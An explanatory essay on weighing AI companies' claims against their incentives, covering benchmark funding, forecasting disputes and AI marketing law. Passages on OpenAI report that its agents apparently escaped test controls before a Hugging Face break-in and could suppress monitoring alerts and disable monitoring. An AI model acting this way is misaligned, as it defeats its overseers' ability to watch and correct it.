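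Evaluators need access to the systems they test, and some need paying clients. The makers of a benchmark also gain attention when a model reaches a milestone on it.

Some stakes reward accuracy instead of persuasion. The AI forecasting company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, so it would lose money if its forecasts were bad. Its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also mentions a developer at a rival firm, Preseen, who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it may owe a lot to luck and is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

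### How much to discount

The size of the discount depends on how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if its content is true than if it is false. It changes a listener's odds as follows:

> odds after hearing it = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. A speaker who benefits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim then multiplies the listener's odds by 1.5, from 0.25 to 0.375, which raises the probability to 27%. If the claim went against the speaker's interest, those rates might be 50% and 5%. Hearing it would then multiply the odds by 10 and raise the probability from 20% to 71%.

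| Kind of claim | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance if false | Probability after hearing it | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serves the speaker | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| hurts the speaker | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |
| the speaker would make it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

The self-serving claim is still some evidence. A listener should ignore it completely only in the last row, where the speaker is equally likely to make it whether or not it is true.

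A company's silence about a result matters more than people expect. If the company would almost certainly advertise a good result, not reporting one lowers the probability that it got one from 20% to 6%. An empty cell in a launch table can therefore be more informative than a full one, at least if the company could easily have run the test.

Three independent speakers with a ratio of 1.5 each would together raise the probability to 46%. If two of them only repeat what the first announced, it stays at 27%.

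Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but estimating them makes a listener consider whether the speaker would have made the claim even if it were false. That depends partly on whether anyone can check it. If outsiders will test a flattering claim next week, and a false one would be embarrassing or illegal, the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Hearing the claim would then raise the probability that it is true from 20% to 69%.

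### Do companies gain by exaggerating danger?

Some critics think that companies' warnings about AI are a form of advertising. This criticism has some merit, because a model that can break into a network can also find the holes in a customer's own network, so a warning about its hacking skills also describes a valuable product. Warnings may also lead to laws that only big companies can afford to follow. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, according to a California Assembly analysis.

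But SB 53 is a poor example of a law that keeps small rivals out. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so they burden Anthropic more than a start-up (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Warnings can also create legal risk for a company, which can't easily claim later that it didn't foresee a danger it had warned about. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

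Bonta also alleges that OpenAI exaggerated in the opposite direction, by assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out. OpenAI replies that it has been open about the incident and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, OpenAI was too reassuring about the subject on which reassuring the public helped its business most.

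It therefore helps to separate general warnings from specific admissions. A company risks little by saying that future AI could be dangerous, and the warning may make its technology sound impressive. But admitting a particular flaw in its current product gives customers a reason to hesitate and gives prosecutors a statement they can use against the company.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the text a model writes while it works, so OpenAI was admitting, against its own interest, that one of its safeguards had weakened. Using the table's figures for a claim against interest, a reader who had given the claim a 20% probability of being true would raise it to 71%.

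A critic could reply that this was a disguised boast, because a model whose thinking is hard to read sounds powerful. If OpenAI would have made the statement with probability 0.25 even if it were false, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability rises only to 33%. Another objection is that the company deserves less credit for candour because California law already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. But a required statement can still be informative. A duty to disclose makes a true admission more likely, and a ban on misleading statements makes a false one less likely, so both increase the ratio.

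Later events favour the higher figure. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both in the lawsuit, which asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. It is hard to believe that OpenAI invents such problems for publicity when they can be used against it in court. But the admission doesn't show how much harder monitoring has become, and it is no reason to believe the flattering figures OpenAI published about the same model.

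### What funding does to results

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many manufacturer-funded trials with many others. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies did not look worse on standard measures of quality, so a reader who checked only those measures would have missed the difference.

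A ratio of 1.27 is a reason to give favourable results from sponsored trials less weight, but far from a reason to ignore them. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of independent trials are then favourable, and a favourable one raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Suppose the figures for sponsored trials are 90% and 37%. These trials are favourable 1.27 times as often, and a favourable one raises the probability to 71%. The figures are invented to match the review's ratio, and other figures would match it too. If the ratio is above 1 only because manufacturers choose more promising drugs to test, no discount is needed.

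AI research doesn't seem to have an estimate of similar quality, but the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry in the first three rounds of its LEAP panel. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the Institute concludes that the groups largely expect the same future.

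This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that people in the industry predict faster progress because they benefit from doing so. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The heads of AI companies do predict much faster progress than the panel's median expert, but they speak for their companies, while panellists answer a survey. Perhaps having a stake affects public statements more than private forecasts, or perhaps people who expect fast progress are the ones who start AI companies.

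OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark and got access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning this. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch AI had kept some problems from OpenAI.

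The arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat and gave Epoch AI a client it might not want to embarrass, but neither proves that anything improper happened. One test is to compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI saw and the problems it never saw, since a model trained on the seen problems should do noticeably better on them. The test is crude, however. With 50 unseen problems and a score of 40%, the standard error is about 7 points, so even a ten-point advantage on the seen problems could be chance.

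In April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, whereas OpenAI had announced roughly 25%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on the answers. Epoch AI published the lower score and later announced that 42% of its own problems had needed correction or removal. This counts in its favour, because both statements could have lost it money or damaged its reputation.

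AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American. Both funders support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and some researchers suspect the funding influenced the survey's questions about extinction.

In her reply for AI Impacts, Grace writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents. She thinks it would be weird to spend about $100,000 to reduce non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to satisfy funders. Elsewhere she says she wrote one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

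These are good answers to a charge of dishonesty but weaker answers to a charge of bias. A foundation doesn't need to influence a researcher if it can pick one who already asks the questions it cares about. Money may be easy to find because funders like such surveys. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, where researchers might have put other dangers first. Still, AI Impacts publishes its questions and tests several wordings, so critics can examine the possible bias, and other teams can ask the same researchers different questions. The other team's 2019 survey found a lower median for very bad outcomes, which suggests how much such choices might matter.

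### Can AI match the best human forecasters?

Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with human forecasters, and both have a stake in the dispute. According to Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment sells forecasts, owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI tools. The Institute runs ForecastBench, which gets more attention when AI catches up with people.

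Half the questions on ForecastBench are about data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting websites where a price or crowd estimate already exists. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who each answered once, in July 2024. Newer AI systems get different questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the best one, built by Cassi AI, was 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because a test with too little data can produce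 one even when skill differs. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the announcement clickbait. It objects that the human scores are two years old and come from individuals working largely alone, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally work in teams and update their answers. It also says that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, require little judgement. Good Judgment suspects that AI systems copy the market, since the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

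The Institute had listed the age of the human scores among its caveats and wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment had made a similar complaint about an earlier Institute summary, which said superforecasters expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the summary left out a passage on why such a win might mean little. The summary did call the significance of a win "debated", so the Institute shortened the caveat without hiding it.

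ForecastBench's data and code are public, which allowed an outsider to check the copying charge. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared each entry's Brier score on market questions with that of the market price itself:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier score minus the market's | Published index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
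| Copying the price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| The Institute's basic models, with the price | not given | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | not given | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. About 90 entries might have been as good as the market, and we would expect about two of those to look significantly better by luck. Two did, but they were Cassi and the superforecasters, the two that other people had already singled out, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

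The scoring rule compares forecasters with the price from ten days after the one they had seen. The later price was more accurate, so Dominus is slightly unfair to forecasters in describing the comparison as one with the price they had seen. Against that earlier price, about three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying it, which is still a poor result.

The analysis weakens both sides' case. Good Judgment is right that most AI systems owe much of their accuracy to the market price. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained an answer by writing that the market's 36% was "about right". Cassi improved on the market price by about as much as the superforecasters did.

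Dominus also found a problem with the index. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index is calculated as

> index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where d is the difference in Brier score from the table and C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions so far. C rises when harder questions enter the pool. The superforecasters' d stayed at −0.0173 while C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, which was enough to lower their score by almost five points. An index from April therefore can't be compared with one from August.

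New results from Metaculus's contests between professional forecasters and AI systems support the Institute. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that Metaculus's professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which is no longer true. Hatch also insists that Metaculus professionals are not the same as Superforecasters. If so, their wins were never good evidence for his firm's position.

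*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) discloses that its author works with Preseen, whose AI finished third in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. His stake is the opposite of Good Judgment's. He says AI forecasters are now close to people, but he compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. This concession deserves more weight than Good Judgment's doubts about the same systems, because it plays down the success of the company he works with.

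The best AI systems now seem about as good on these questions as individual superforecasters were in 2024. Nobody has publicly tested them against superforecasters who work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. Hatch proposes a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment fears that it will again compare forecasts at only one point in time.

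### What outsiders can verify

Outside researchers can rerun a test to confirm that a model gets the stated score with the stated test setup. A rerun can't show what was in the training data, or how many other tests the company ran and didn't mention. Researchers also need the model to be released, or the company's permission to test it.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine unreleased models and internal records and interview staff. If the evaluator rated 100 random tasks to check Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. That would be enough to detect the error if the true figure were 10%, but not if it were 22%. The evaluator still can't see records that the company withholds, and readers can't see the ones it redacts, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. An evaluator who hopes to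 be invited back also has an incentive to soften criticism. A contract that guarantees access for several years and allows publication without the company's approval would weaken that incentive.

An audit compares what a company did with a written standard. If a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking skills before release, an auditor can check the dates and the test records. But when the standard is the company's own safety plan, an auditor may report full compliance with a plan that is too weak. Readers should ask who wrote the standard and also who chose and pays the auditor, since a company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one.

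None of these checks helps much with claims about the future. An auditor can confirm that a forecaster's spreadsheet gives the year 2028, but can't confirm that the forecast is right.

### What the law punishes

American law punishes false claims mostly when sellers make them about their products. An advocate who misquotes a survey or a sceptic who misstates a score usually risks only embarrassment.

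Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised an accuracy of 98%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the tool had learned to classify only academic writing and that testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, which an FTC official called "no better than a coin toss". The Commission approved the final order in the case on 28 August 2025, as reported in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

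Under the order, Workado may make claims about such tools only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence and send the FTC compliance reports. The Commission's summary lists no fine, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim, which few AI companies do for their benchmark scores.

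The FTC's own number needs the same care as Workado's. According to the FTC's notice, the tool correctly classified about 53% of *AI-generated* non-academic text. The notice doesn't say how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing, so the 53% alone doesn't show that it is as bad as a coin toss, which would flag half of all human writing. If the tool flagged only 5%, it would be useful, though still far from 98% accurate.

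Texas settled a similar case in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose AI drafts notes for hospitals. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General found that this figure was likely inaccurate. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its figure, according to Healthcare Dive. The company paid nothing but accepted stricter rules for its marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

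By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors to support its claim with 95% confidence. Even without knowing how the software works, a hospital could have asked how many notes the company had checked.

Regulators and prosecutors also act against companies that mislead investors about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed the app's purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers completed them by hand. These cases are about whether companies used AI as they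 claimed, which is much easier to prove than whether an estimate of what AI will do in three years is exaggerated.

California's SB 53 is unusual because it covers statements about danger. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers of the most advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety plans. The wording doesn't limit the ban to reassuring statements, so it seems to also cover exaggerated danger.

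The ban has large gaps. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which probably protects most forecasts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the ban doesn't cover inflated benchmark scores or claims about jobs. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

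Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the worry that companies will find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The law reduces that danger by requiring large developers to publish some information, but it can't make executives speak frankly in interviews.

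Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on broader state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. His numbers also deserve scrutiny, because he is an elected official who wants to win a prominent case. He described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but without a denominator, we can't tell from that count how often OpenAI's agents misbehave.

In July 2026 Illinois went further than California by enacting SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from disclosure to verification. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, and the law has rules on the auditor's access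 and on publishing the results. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028, so at least until then the public will rely on checks that the companies allow.
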